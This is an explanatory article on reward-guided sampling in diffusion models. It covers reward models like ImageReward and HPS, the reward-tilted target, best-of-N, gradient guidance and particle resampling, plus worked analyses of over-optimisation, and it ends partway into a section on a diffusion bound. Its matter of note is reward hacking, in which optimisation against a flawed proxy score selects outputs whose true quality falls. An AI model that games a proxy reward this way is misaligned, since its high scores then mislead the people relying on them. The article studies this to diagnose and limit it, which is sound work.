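# Reward-guided sampling in diffusion models: how errors in the reward model reach the samples

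## How a reward model selects or steers diffusion samples

A diffusion model generates an image, a protein sequence or some other output by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Training fits the model to a large body of data, but doesn't make it favour the pictures a particular user would like or the molecules that bind to a chosen target. Reward-guided sampling is one way to get such outputs without changing the weights of the pretrained model (the base model). A second function, the reward model, scores each output, and the sampler keeps the outputs that score well or steers unfinished ones towards a higher score.

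The reward model's score is a proxy reward. The true reward is what the user cares about, such as how good the picture looks or how tightly the molecule binds. The two agree on most ordinary outputs, which makes the reward model useful. Under strong optimisation, however, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### From noise to a finished output

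Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, describe the standard construction. A forward process takes a training example x₀ and mixes in Gaussian noise, step after step, until nothing of the example remains. Many small additions of Gaussian noise amount to one large addition, so the state after t steps has a simple form:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

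Here ε is a vector of standard Gaussian noise, and aₜ shrinks from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. Generation runs the process backwards. For that the sampler needs the score function, which, despite its name, has nothing to do with the reward model's score. It is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data, and it points in the direction in which a noisy state becomes more probable fastest. A neural network learns to estimate it at every noise level. One backward step is then

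xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ + βₜ · sₜ(xₜ)) / √(1 − βₜ) + √βₜ · z

where sₜ is the estimated score function, βₜ is the small share of noise that the forward process added at step t, and z is fresh noise. The sampler draws pure noise and repeats the step until it reaches a finished output.

The same network also yields a prediction of that finished output at every point along the way. The mixing formula has two unknowns, x₀ and ε, and an estimate of either one fixes the other. The score function is, up to a known factor, the expected noise with its sign reversed. Rearranging gives what statisticians call Tweedie's formula:

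x̂₀(xₜ) = (xₜ + (1 − aₜ) · sₜ(xₜ)) / √aₜ

The prediction of the finished output is an average over all the outputs that could have produced the noisy state xₜ. Early in sampling, that average covers many different pictures, so it is blurry. Near the end, few possible outputs remain, and the prediction is almost the final picture. Most methods that intervene partway through sampling depend on this prediction.

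Flow models work in much the same way. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses a version in which the noisy state is a straight-line mixture, (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, and the network learns the average velocity ε − x₀ along the line. Subtracting t times the velocity from the current state gives the predicted output. The usual sampler for a flow model adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the result. Several methods below use this property. Most image models run in a compressed latent space, so a decoder must turn each prediction into pixels before a reward model can score it, which adds computation. For sequences such as proteins, masked diffusion models hide and reveal tokens instead of adding and removing Gaussian noise.

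### How people's choices become a score

Most reward models for images learn from comparisons. A person looks at two images made from the same prompt and picks one. The usual statistical model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, write as

P(x₁ preferred to x₂, given prompt c) = σ(r(c, x₁) − r(c, x₂))

where r is the reward model and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(c, winner) − r(c, loser)) over the comparisons. A gap of one point means that the model gives the better image a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of two points means 88%.

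This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all images for one prompt does not change it. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score does not measure absolute quality. The comparisons also constrain the function only on the kinds of image that people compared. The network still outputs a score for images unlike any of those (out-of-distribution images), but no comparison data support it.

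A handful of scorers recur in the image experiments. The oldest, CLIPScore (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021), uses no preference data. It relies on CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image–caption pairs from the web to separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. The score is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and the text, with negative values set to zero.

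LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets, trained its aesthetic predictor on people's ratings of how much they liked an image, from 1 to 10. The first version was a linear model, fitted on 5,000 examples, that predicted the rating from the image's CLIP vector. The second version is a small neural network trained on 176,000 ratings, according to *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025). Neither version takes the prompt as an input, so an attractive image doesn't score lower for failing to match the prompt.

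Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, recruited annotators to rate images for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then to rank four to nine images per prompt in order of preference. The rankings gave 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. The reward model trained on these pairs outputs a single number, which can be negative.

PickScore is a large CLIP model fine-tuned on 583,747 human comparisons between pairs of images. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected the comparisons for *Pick-a-Pic* through a web application in which people typed their own prompts, received two images and chose one or declared a tie. The score is a scaled dot product of the text and image vectors.

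The Human Preference Score (HPS) series has three versions. The first used about 25,000 choices that users of the chat platform Discord made among images from Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned CLIP on 798,090 choices by contractors, who were instructed to consider how well the image matches the text and how good the image is. Its score is a CLIP similarity multiplied by 100. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with a vision-language model and trained it on 1.17 million comparisons. Users of the image service Midjourney labelled a portion of these, and for the rest, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair on aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence. The model outputs a mean score and a spread that estimates the score's uncertainty.

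On the test set for the second HPS version, Wu and colleagues found that plain CLIP picked the image people preferred in 65.1% of pairs, ImageReward in 74.0%, PickScore in 79.8% and their own scorer in 83.3%. Two individual annotators agreed with each other in 78.1% of pairs. On the ImageReward test set, which has only Stable Diffusion images, their scorer reached 65.7% and two annotators agreed in 65.3% of pairs. A scorer can therefore do as well as a person and still miss between a sixth and a third of the pairs. Some of these misses come from noise in human taste, and others are systematic. The test pairs are also ordinary outputs, unlike the images a reward model has to score when a sampler is searching for high scores.

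Outside images, the reward often measures something other than preference. For proteins and molecules, it may come from a regression model fitted to laboratory measurements or a physics program that estimates how well a molecule docks.

### The formal target

Almost all of this work shares one statement of the goal. Let p be the distribution of outputs from the base model. The sampler should produce outputs from a distribution q that makes the following as large as possible:

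(average reward under q) − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p)

The KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), is the average under q of log(q(x)/p(x)). It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as q concentrates on outputs that the base model rarely makes. Without this penalty, the best q would put all its weight on whichever output scores highest, however strange. λ sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty.

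The problem has an exact solution, the reward-tilted distribution:

q(x) = p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, call this solution q̃. For any candidate q, the objective works out as (1/λ) · (log Z − KL(q ‖ q̃)). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is at its best, zero, only when q equals q̃. In their tutorial, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, use the same target with α in place of 1/λ, and present the main sampling methods as different approximations to it.

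If the base model makes two images equally often and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-reward image becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1 and about 148 times as likely at λ = 5. Because of the exponential, even a moderate λ can have a severe effect, and λ has no meaning apart from the units of the reward. In the HPS v2 benchmark, the average scores of weak and strong image generators differ by about five points. ImageReward averages for six generators, on prompts from real users, span about one and a half points. The same λ therefore steers samples with quite different strength under the two reward models.

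Tilting only reweights the base model's outputs, so an output that the base model would never make stays impossible, whatever its reward. If the reward is the log-probability that an image belongs to some class, then by Bayes' rule λ = 1 gives exactly the base model's distribution for that class. Classifier guidance, a 2021 technique for making a diffusion model produce a chosen class, is therefore an early form of reward-guided sampling.

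### The value of a partly denoised state

The target concerns finished outputs, but the sampler has to act on unfinished ones. What it needs to know is how promising a noisy state is. The standard measure is the soft value function:

Vₜ(xₜ) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ]

The expectation is over all finished outputs the base model could reach from xₜ. Suppose a state is equally likely to lead to an image with reward 0 or one with reward 2. The average reward is 1, but at λ = 1 the value is 1.43, because later steps can still steer sampling toward the better image.

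If the exact values were known, the sampler could multiply the base model's distribution over next states by exp(λ Vₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁)) at each step. Uehara and colleagues give the theorem that this procedure, run from pure noise to the end, produces the reward-tilted distribution exactly. But nobody has the exact values, because computing them requires an expectation over every output the state could lead to, and this expectation has no formula for a neural reward model. A general shortcut is also unlikely, since recent proofs cited in *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) show that exact tilting is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards.

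The value estimate that takes the least compute is r(x̂₀(xₜ)), the reward model's score for the predicted output. It requires one prediction, one decoding and one scoring. It is biased because the score of an averaged image generally differs from the average score of the possible images. If a state could become a black cat or a white cat, the prediction is a grey smear, which may score far below either cat. Such predictions are also out of distribution for the reward model, since its annotators compared finished pictures. Xu and colleagues looked at how ImageReward scores these predictions during a 40-step run. All the scores were low for the first 15 steps, so the estimate gives a sampler very little guidance that early. Better generations began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores became a reasonably reliable guide to quality only after step 30.

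A second estimate comes from running the base model to the end several times from the same state and averaging exp(λ r) over the results. This is closer to the definition but needs many extra denoising runs at every step. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) notes that estimates of the resulting gradient converge to the correct value as the number of samples grows, but are biased at any fixed number. They can also be very noisy, because a few rare high-reward samples dominate the average.

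The remaining option is to train a network that takes the noisy state and outputs its value. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* joins the early layers of a diffusion model, which can already process noisy inputs, to the later layers of a pretrained reward model, then fine-tunes the result briefly. Building a CLIP-based value model for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way took about 10 hours on one processor. The network is trained to predict the plain expected reward instead of the soft value, which made training more stable. The two quantities agree only to leading order in the reward's scale, so even a well-trained network estimates something slightly different from the soft value.

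For the true values, exp(λ Vₜ(xₜ)) equals the average of exp(λ Vₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁)) over the next states. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) points out that estimated values need not satisfy this relation. The mismatch affects some samplers more than others.

### Best-of-N and noise search

Best-of-N is the simplest method. The user draws N outputs from the base model, scores each finished output and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no gradient or value estimate, the N runs can happen in parallel, and the reward model can be any program that returns a number. Kirstain and colleagues used best-of-N with PickScore, varying the wording of the prompt as well as the starting noise.

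Best-of-N sampling requires N complete sampling runs and N scorings, with diminishing returns as N grows. If the desired kind of image appears once in a thousand draws, a user needs about 700 draws for an even chance of seeing one. More generally, Goyal and colleagues state that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the divergence between the base distribution and the desired one. This inefficiency also limits how much a faulty reward model can distort the result, because the base model generates every candidate without the reward model's influence, and selecting from a modest number of them cannot move the result very far from what the base model usually produces.

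Noise search concentrates the same amount of compute around promising starting noises. With a deterministic sampler, each starting noise corresponds to one output. The search scores the outputs from a few random noises, keeps the best noise, tries small variations of it, and repeats the process from the best variation. Whether this beats independent draws depends on whether similar noises give similar scores. The search still needs no gradient. The number of full sampling runs is the number of candidates per round times the number of rounds, and the rounds have to run one after another.

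### Gradient guidance

Gradient guidance changes the path of a single sample. At each denoising step, the network predicts the finished output from the current noisy state, the decoder turns the prediction into an image, and the reward model scores the image. The sampler then backpropagates through the reward model, the decoder and the denoising network to get the gradient of the score with respect to that state, and adds a multiple of the gradient to the ordinary step.

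This method is justified as an approximation to the ideal step. When steps are small, a first-order expansion of the value makes the reweighted distribution Gaussian again, with the same spread and a mean shifted by λ σₜ² ∇Vₜ(xₜ), where σₜ² is the variance of the noise added at that step. Flow models apply the same correction to the velocity. In practice, r(x̂₀(xₜ)) replaces Vₜ, so the method uses the gradient of a biased estimate.

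Gradient guidance needs only one denoising run per sample, but each step takes much more compute and memory because of the long backward pass. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* gives some idea of this overhead. Its value model takes the noisy latent directly, and swapping it into diffusion posterior sampling, a widely used form of gradient guidance, made that method 3.7 times faster and halved its peak memory.

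Steering samples with the reward's gradient requires a differentiable reward model. Neural image scorers are differentiable, but many rewards in chemistry, including docking simulations, models built on molecular fingerprints and tree-based predictors such as XGBoost, give no usable gradient. Uehara and colleagues describe a workaround that uses a rough differentiable model to propose the steps and a more accurate non-differentiable one to select among the results.

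### Noise optimisation

Noise optimisation treats the whole sampler as one function from noise to output. It runs the sampler, scores the finished output, computes the gradient of the score with respect to the noise, adjusts the noise slightly to raise the score and runs the sampler again. After tens or hundreds of rounds it returns the best output. ReNO (reward-based noise optimisation) does this with image generators that need only one denoising step, so each round is short. Direct noise optimisation does the same with ordinary multi-step samplers and also adjusts the noise injected during sampling.

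This method uses the reward model to score only finished outputs, which avoids relying on blurry predictions or value estimates. However, the gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory for a sampler with many steps. The method also needs a differentiable reward, unless the user accepts a cruder gradient estimated from many trial perturbations.

This family also fits the formal target poorly, because gradient ascent looks for a maximum rather than drawing from a distribution. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) likewise separates inference-time methods that solve an optimisation problem from those that aim at the tilted distribution. The requirement that the noise still look Gaussian keeps the result near the base model. A random Gaussian vector with 16,384 coordinates, the size of a typical image latent,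 has a length very close to 128, but an optimiser can easily move the noise away from that length. The denoising network then receives an input unlike any it was trained on, so implementations usually penalise noise that would be improbable as a random draw. Checking only the length is not enough, since a vector can have the right length and still contain a very non-random pattern.

### Particle resampling

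Particle resampling runs many partial samples, called particles, in parallel and shifts computation towards the promising ones before they finish. The basic version is sequential Monte Carlo, an older statistical technique. It starts N particles from independent noise and takes one ordinary denoising step with each. It then estimates the value of each new state, gives each particle the weight exp(λ · (new value − old value)), and draws N particles with replacement in proportion to these weights. Particles whose value rose tend to be duplicated and the others dropped. The denoising, weighting and resampling repeat until the samples are complete. Feynman–Kac steering, a version common in image generation, computes the values from the predicted finished output.

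Most implementations resample only when the weights become uneven. They usually measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of about 1.9.

When the weights are multiplied along a particle's history, the intermediate values cancel, so the product depends only on the first and last values. If the last value is the reward model's score of the finished output, errors in the intermediate estimates make the method less efficient but don't change its target distribution. This holds only for a very large number of particles, and real runs often use few. Strong reward pressure can also make the population collapse, so that a batch consists of copies of one output.

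In soft value-based decoding (SVDD), each particle draws M candidates for its own next state, and one is selected with probability proportional to exp(λ · value). Particles never compete with one another, so they stay different. Uehara and colleagues recommend SVDD when the main aim is to raise the reward, and consider sequential Monte Carlo more competitive when the pressure towards high reward is moderate, where it helps to discard weak particles across the whole batch. When λ is very large, SVDD approaches a beam search that always takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. SVDD normalises the weights separately at each step, so the intermediate value estimates do not cancel. If the estimates at neighbouring steps are inconsistent, SVDD targets a distribution other than the tilted one, even with unlimited candidates.

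Neither method needs gradients, but both need a value estimate for every particle or candidate at every selection step, which adds computation. Goyal and colleagues timed a related method, CoDe, which compares candidates every five steps of a 500-step run, using the LAION predictor as the reward. It took about 22 times as long as plain sampling with 4 candidates and about 180 times as long with 40. Their own method, which combines 4 candidates with gradient guidance, took 29 to 41 times as long as plain sampling.

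### Fine-tuning on the same reward

Fine-tuning, the alternative to all four families, changes the base model itself. It usually starts from the same objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty, and so has the same ideal solution. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) argues that many apparently different fine-tuning methods estimate the same value gradient that guided samplers use. In one early method, Xu and colleagues ran the sampler to a random step among the last ten of 40, predicted the finished image and scored it with ImageReward. They then backpropagated the score into the model's weights, mixing in some of the original training loss to limit overfitting.

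Fine-tuning requires extra computation once, during training, and the model then samples at normal speed. Reward-guided sampling requires extra computation for every output, but the user can change the reward or λ between requests. Uehara and colleagues also consider guided sampling more stable, because changing individual samples is easier than changing a whole model, though for molecules they base this partly on their own experience with rewards that are hard to optimise. Goyal and colleagues list over-optimisation as a drawback of fine-tuning, but a mistaken reward distorts both methods if they have the same target. A fine-tuned model carries the mistake into every later sample, whereas a guided sampler returns to the unchanged base model when the user switches the guidance off.

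### A wrong reward and a wrong sampler

When a guided sample scores well and looks bad, the fault can lie in either of two places.

If the reward model is wrong, the tilted distribution is the wrong target, and even a perfect sampler would reproduce the error. When the reward model overrates some kind of output by δ, tilting gives that kind exp(λδ) times the weight it should have relative to correctly rated outputs. An output that scores high because of such an error rather than its quality is an example of reward hacking.

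The sampler may also miss its target even when the reward is correct. Dandapanthula and Boffi studied cases where the reward is correct by construction and the tilted distribution is known exactly. They found that a standard guided sampler still overshoots because it estimates values from few samples. They also call this reward hacking, meaning a high reward at the expense of fidelity to the base model. Other researchers use the term just as broadly, so a report of "reward hacking" does not by itself show that the reward model was at fault.

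The right remedy depends on whether the sampler or the reward model is at fault. More particles or a better value estimate will reduce the sampler's error, but may make the outcome worse if the reward model is at fault, because a weak search often misses the outputs that exploit its flaws. The two errors can also make each other worse. A sampler that overshoots produces unusual outputs, where the reward model has the least training data.

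In a simulation, an experimenter can separate the reward model's errors from the sampler's by using an exact reward, so that any failure comes from the sampler. Best-of-N provides a partial check on the reward model. It uses no value estimates, so if the images it selects are bad but score highly, the error is probably in the reward model. Errors in guided or resampled images are harder to trace, because the true reward is a person's judgement and there is no formula for the tilted distribution to compare the samples against.

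## Analysis: what selection does to a reward model's errors

Best-of-N shows the effect of a faulty reward model without the errors that biased samplers add. Elementary probability is enough to work out this effect, and two small examples cover much of it.

### Independent error

Suppose the true value V of an output follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is S = V + E, where the error E is also standard normal and is independent of V. The variances add, so the score has variance 2 and standard deviation of about 1.41.

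The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the best of 100 outputs has an expected score of 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. V and E have the same spread, so on average each accounts for half of any given score. The expected true value of the selected output is therefore about 1.77.

The score overstates the result by a factor of two, but selection still helps a lot, because an unselected output has an average value of 0. The expected true value keeps rising with more draws, reaching about 2.29 with 1,000. With 100 draws, a perfect reward model would have reached 2.51, so the error removes a little under 30% of the possible gain.

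*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal variables. The share of a high score that reflects true value is Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)), where V is the true value and E is the error. If the error has nine times the variance of the true value, only a tenth of the score reflects true value, which then rises slowly as selection gets stronger but never falls. Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall in their experiments, so they concluded that the errors in their reward models could not all have been of this kind.

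### A rare flaw

Now suppose a reward model scores ordinary outputs exactly right, and their true values are again standard normal. One output in a hundred exploits a flaw in the model and gets a score of 5, though its true value is −3.

If none of the N candidates is an exploit, the best ordinary one wins. If at least one is, it wins almost every time, because an ordinary output scores above 5 only about three times in ten million. Let m be the average of the largest of N standard normal draws. Then

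expected true value ≈ 0.99ᴺ · m − 3 · (1 − 0.99ᴺ)

- **N = 4:** 0.961 × 1.03 − 3 × 0.039 = 0.87
- **N = 16:** 0.851 × 1.77 − 3 × 0.149 = 1.06
- **N = 100:** 0.366 × 2.51 − 3 × 0.634 = −0.98

The expected score takes the same formula with +5 in place of −3:

| N | Chance of an exploit among the candidates | Expected score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.19 | 0.87 |
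| 11 | 10% | 1.94 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.09 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | −3.00 |

The true value peaks at N = 11 and drops below that of an unselected output between N = 50 and N = 60. The score keeps rising throughout, so a user who watches only the score won't notice the decline.

The formal target from the previous section does worse here than best-of-N. At λ = 1, tilting multiplies the weight of the exploits by e⁵, which raises their share from 1% to 48% and gives an expected true value of −0.90. Even the best λ, about 0.4, gives an expected true value of only 0.18. Tilting weights samples by the size of their scores, so the damage depends on how far the reward model overshoots. An exploit that scores 50 does no more damage than one that scores 5 under best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates.

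### Why average accuracy is a poor guide

Of these two reward models, only the second fails under selection, but most people who compared them on a test set would choose it. It ranks two random outputs correctly about 98% of the time, compared with 75% for the first. It also has a lower mean squared error (0.64 against 1) and a slightly higher correlation with the true value (0.73 against 0.71).

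Exploits make up 1% of the outputs in a random test but 63% of those selected by best-of-100, which raises the mean squared error from 0.64 to about 41. Best-of-N can make any kind of output up to N times as common, so it can multiply the mean squared error by up to N. The harm depends on the errors in the highest scores, and these can be very large even when the average error is small.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, put the same point in a formula for the tilted distribution. They rescale the scores so that those of the base model's outputs are uniform between 0 and 1. If g(u) is the true value of an output whose score is u, the expected true value after tilting is

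λ · ∫ g(u) · exp(λu) du / (exp(λ) − 1)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. At λ = 10, the top tenth of the scores carries 63% of the weight and the entire bottom half carries less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues then compared reward models with different mistakes, all at the same distance from the base model. When the model reversed the order of the best outputs, results looked acceptable under weak optimisation and collapsed under strong optimisation. When it ranked only the best 10% correctly and got the rest wrong, results came close to the optimum at moderate strength.

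*Whether or Where?* (2026) makes this argument about best-of-N, where accuracy, calibration and average margin all describe a region from which samples are seldom selected. In its analysis, the tail determines whether reward hacking can happen, and the overall correlation determines the N at which it appears. For trained language models, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the system optimised against it, and finds that reward models of similar accuracy can lead to quite different results.

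Average error is useful only alongside coverage, which measures how much more often a desired policy produces its outputs than the base model does. If the policy concentrates on a 1% slice of the base model's outputs, the coverage coefficient C is 100. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that for any selection method there are cases where the result falls short of the desired policy by at least a quarter of √(C · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's outputs. So the rarer the outputs a user wants, the smaller the average error has to be. They also prove that best-of-N eventually over-optimises as N grows, and they propose a cautious form of rejection sampling whose guarantee doesn't weaken with N.

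The effect of selection also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more common. They consider the case where the error is independent of the true value. If both are light-tailed and the true value has no upper limit, stronger optimisation can raise the true value indefinitely. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the expected true value of outputs with very high scores falls back to that of an unselected output, because such scores almost always come from one enormous error.

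Kwa and colleagues examined language reward models and found score distributions that look light-tailed. Light tails don't rule out harm, however. The error in the second example is bounded, and therefore light-tailed, but it still causes harm because it is linked to the true value, so that the overrated outputs are also the bad ones. Kwa and colleagues say that error and true value seem not to be independent in practice. Independence would be a strange assumption for image scorers, since whatever leads a network to overrate an image, such as oversaturated colours, also affects how the image looks.

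### How far best-of-N can move from the base model

Gao and many others measure the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-N, a short calculation gives its value. Rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random output has a uniformly distributed u. The best of N has density N · uᴺ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density under the density itself:

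KL = log N + (N − 1) · E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

because log u averages −1/N under this density. The result is 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The units are nats, the usual unit for natural logarithms.

Researchers treated the formula as exact for years, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many samples the user draws, the divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), the value at which the better output is certain, whereas the formula grows without limit. The bound is nearly exact when N is small enough that the same output is unlikely to be drawn twice. This should usually hold for images, because their space is practically continuous. Beirami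 and colleagues note that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models.

A small KL divergence keeps the outputs close to the base model overall, but it gives little protection against a flaw that the base model triggers fairly often. A sampler that produces only outputs from a class with base probability p can have a KL divergence as low as log(1/p). For the 1% exploit this is 4.6 nats, and at N = 100, where the bound is 3.6 nats, exploits already make up most of the selected outputs. By contrast, 100 draws find a flaw with a base rate of one in a million only about once in 10,000 attempts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also says that whether best-of-N finds a rare exploit depends on its probability under the base model and on the number of draws.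 Gradient guidance and noise optimisation are not limited in this way, because they move towards high scores instead of relying on random draws to find them.

### The curve fitted to language models

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure over-optimisation systematically. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers from a language model, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and looked up what the gold model thought of them. For best-of-N the gold reward followed

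R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and R is the gain over the base model. The gain rises almost in proportion to d at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. They chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it with an experiment up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, where it still fitted.

The two worked examples help to interpret α and β. With independent normal error, the true gain is roughly proportional to √(log N), and hence to d, with no downturn. The proxy score also rises roughly in proportion to d, but more steeply. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to ordinary noise. They attribute most of β to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the relation between proxy and gold reward no longer holds. β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger.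 More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly did better than chance.

The curve is an empirical fit, and its shape is only approximate. Beyond the peak it falls without limit, whereas the true value in the second example can't fall below −3. It also describes the gap between two language reward models, so it leaves out the gold model's own errors about human preferences. Values of d are also not comparable across methods. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimisation, and followed a different curve. A KL limit that works for best-of-N is therefore little help in deciding where to stop gradient guidance.

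In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues couldn't determine. They treat the true rewards as independent normal draws and prove that the achievable gain grows as √(min(log M, K)), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the predicted dependence on M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

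If the law carries over to images, preference data has steeply diminishing returns. The training set of the third HPS version is almost 50% larger than the second's, but its √(log M) is less than 2% larger. The law also implies that the safe amount of optimisation grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Both conclusions concern the best achievable result, and a reward model with a specific flaw can do much worse.

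### Choosing where to stop

If the true reward rises and then falls, the user wants to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this point the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Beyond it, the true reward declines while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. In the second example, the threshold is N = 11.

They study best-of-N and soft best-of-N, which draws N outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). When λ is near zero, the score barely affects the choice, and as λ becomes very large, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The user can therefore weaken the selection by lowering λ without changing N.

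Their analysis also replaces each score with its rank u between 0 and 1, and follows the true reward r(u) from the lowest-scored outputs to the highest. They distinguish four cases by whether r is rising or falling at the two ends:

- **Rising at both ends:** more selection always helps.
- **Rising at the bottom and falling at the top:** the true reward improves and then declines, which is reward hacking.
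- **Falling at the bottom and rising at the top:** it declines first and recovers later.
- **Falling at both ends:** selection does harm from the start.

Behind this list is a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, whatever the true reward looks like, so long as it is bounded. As stated, the theorem is too strong. The proof relies on a result about how often a smoothed function can change sign, but applies it to a function that itself changes with N, which that result doesn't allow. The second worked example is a counterexample. Its true value peaks at N = 11, falls to −3, and climbs again after some millions of draws, when ordinary outputs with scores above 5 start to appear. (Capping all true values at ±10 makes them bounded and changes nothing here.)

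For best-of-N, the conclusion holds when r(u) rises to a single peak and then falls. This shape is plausible for a reward model that is reliable on ordinary outputs and wrong about those it ranks highest, but it is an assumption that users would have to check. Even if it holds, the peak of r(u) can lie so low in the ranking that the threshold is below N = 1, and any selection makes the results worse.

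At the threshold, a slightly larger N neither helps nor hurts. For best-of-N this condition is

∫ r(u) · (1 + N · log u) · uᴺ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor in brackets is negative for low ranks and positive for high ones. At N = 11 it changes sign at about the 91st percentile, so the condition weighs the true rewards of roughly the top 9% of outputs against those of the rest. For soft best-of-N, the corresponding condition is zero covariance between true reward and proxy rank among the selected outputs. As long as that covariance is positive, higher-ranked outputs still tend to be better, and selecting harder raises the average true reward.

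To use HedgeTune, the method Khalaf and colleagues build on these conditions, the user collects outputs from the base model and obtains a proxy score and a true score for each. The method converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates the left-hand side of the condition from the data, and searches for the setting at which it is zero. For best-of-N, it rounds this setting to a whole number. The user runs this procedure once and needs no access to the base model's internals.

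The paired scores are the hardest requirement to meet. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores from a stronger but slower reward model, or from a language model acting as judge. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes the tuned parameters as specific to a dataset, so a new kind of prompt may need new calibration. The calibration sample also has to be large enough to contain the flaw. If 1% of outputs exploit the reward model, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no exploit, and the method would then recommend the largest N available. With 300 outputs, the chance falls to 5%.

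All the tests were on language models. In the first, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and deliberately reversed the proxy's relation to the true reward among the highest-scored answers. With only the top 5% reversed, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In the second, they trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where over-optimisation appeared, adjusting N or λ recovered the peak true reward. In some runs the proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, and the best setting was not to select.

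*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives some independent support for the soft version. With a weak reward model, results got worse at large N, and selecting less strictly reduced the decline. The formulas would apply unchanged to diffusion models, since they involve only scores, but there is no cheap and trustworthy source of true scores for images. A second image scorer could supply them, but if it makes the same errors as the first, the calibration will miss those errors.

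### A bound for diffusion models

The analysis so far treats the generator as a black box, whereas *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a diffusion model directly. The method fits a reward model to a small labelled dataset, uses it to label a much larger unlabelled one, and trains a diffusion model that takes the desired reward, a, as an input. This differs slightly from reward-guided sampling with a fixed base model.

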